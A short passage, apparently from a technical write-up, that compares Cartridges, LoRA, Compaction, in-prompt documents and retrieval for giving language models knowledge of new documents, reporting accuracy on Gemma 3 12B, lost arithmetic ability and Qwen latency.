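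The success of Cartridges may also depend on the model. With a single document on Gemma 3 12B, they averaged 37.3, compared with 50.8 for LoRA, 65.2 for Compaction and 68.9 for putting the document in the prompt. They also damaged Gemma's general abilities, lowering its arithmetic score from 88.7% to 36.1%. On Qwen, LoRA caused no measurable loss of general abilities.

Retrieval therefore remains the more accurate choice for most questions about new documents, but it takes more computing time per question. Qwen took 400–800 milliseconds to process 120,000 tokens of retrieved text, compared with 30–50 milliseconds to load ten Cartridges at a twentieth of the size. With LoRA, the model processes only the question, however long the document was.
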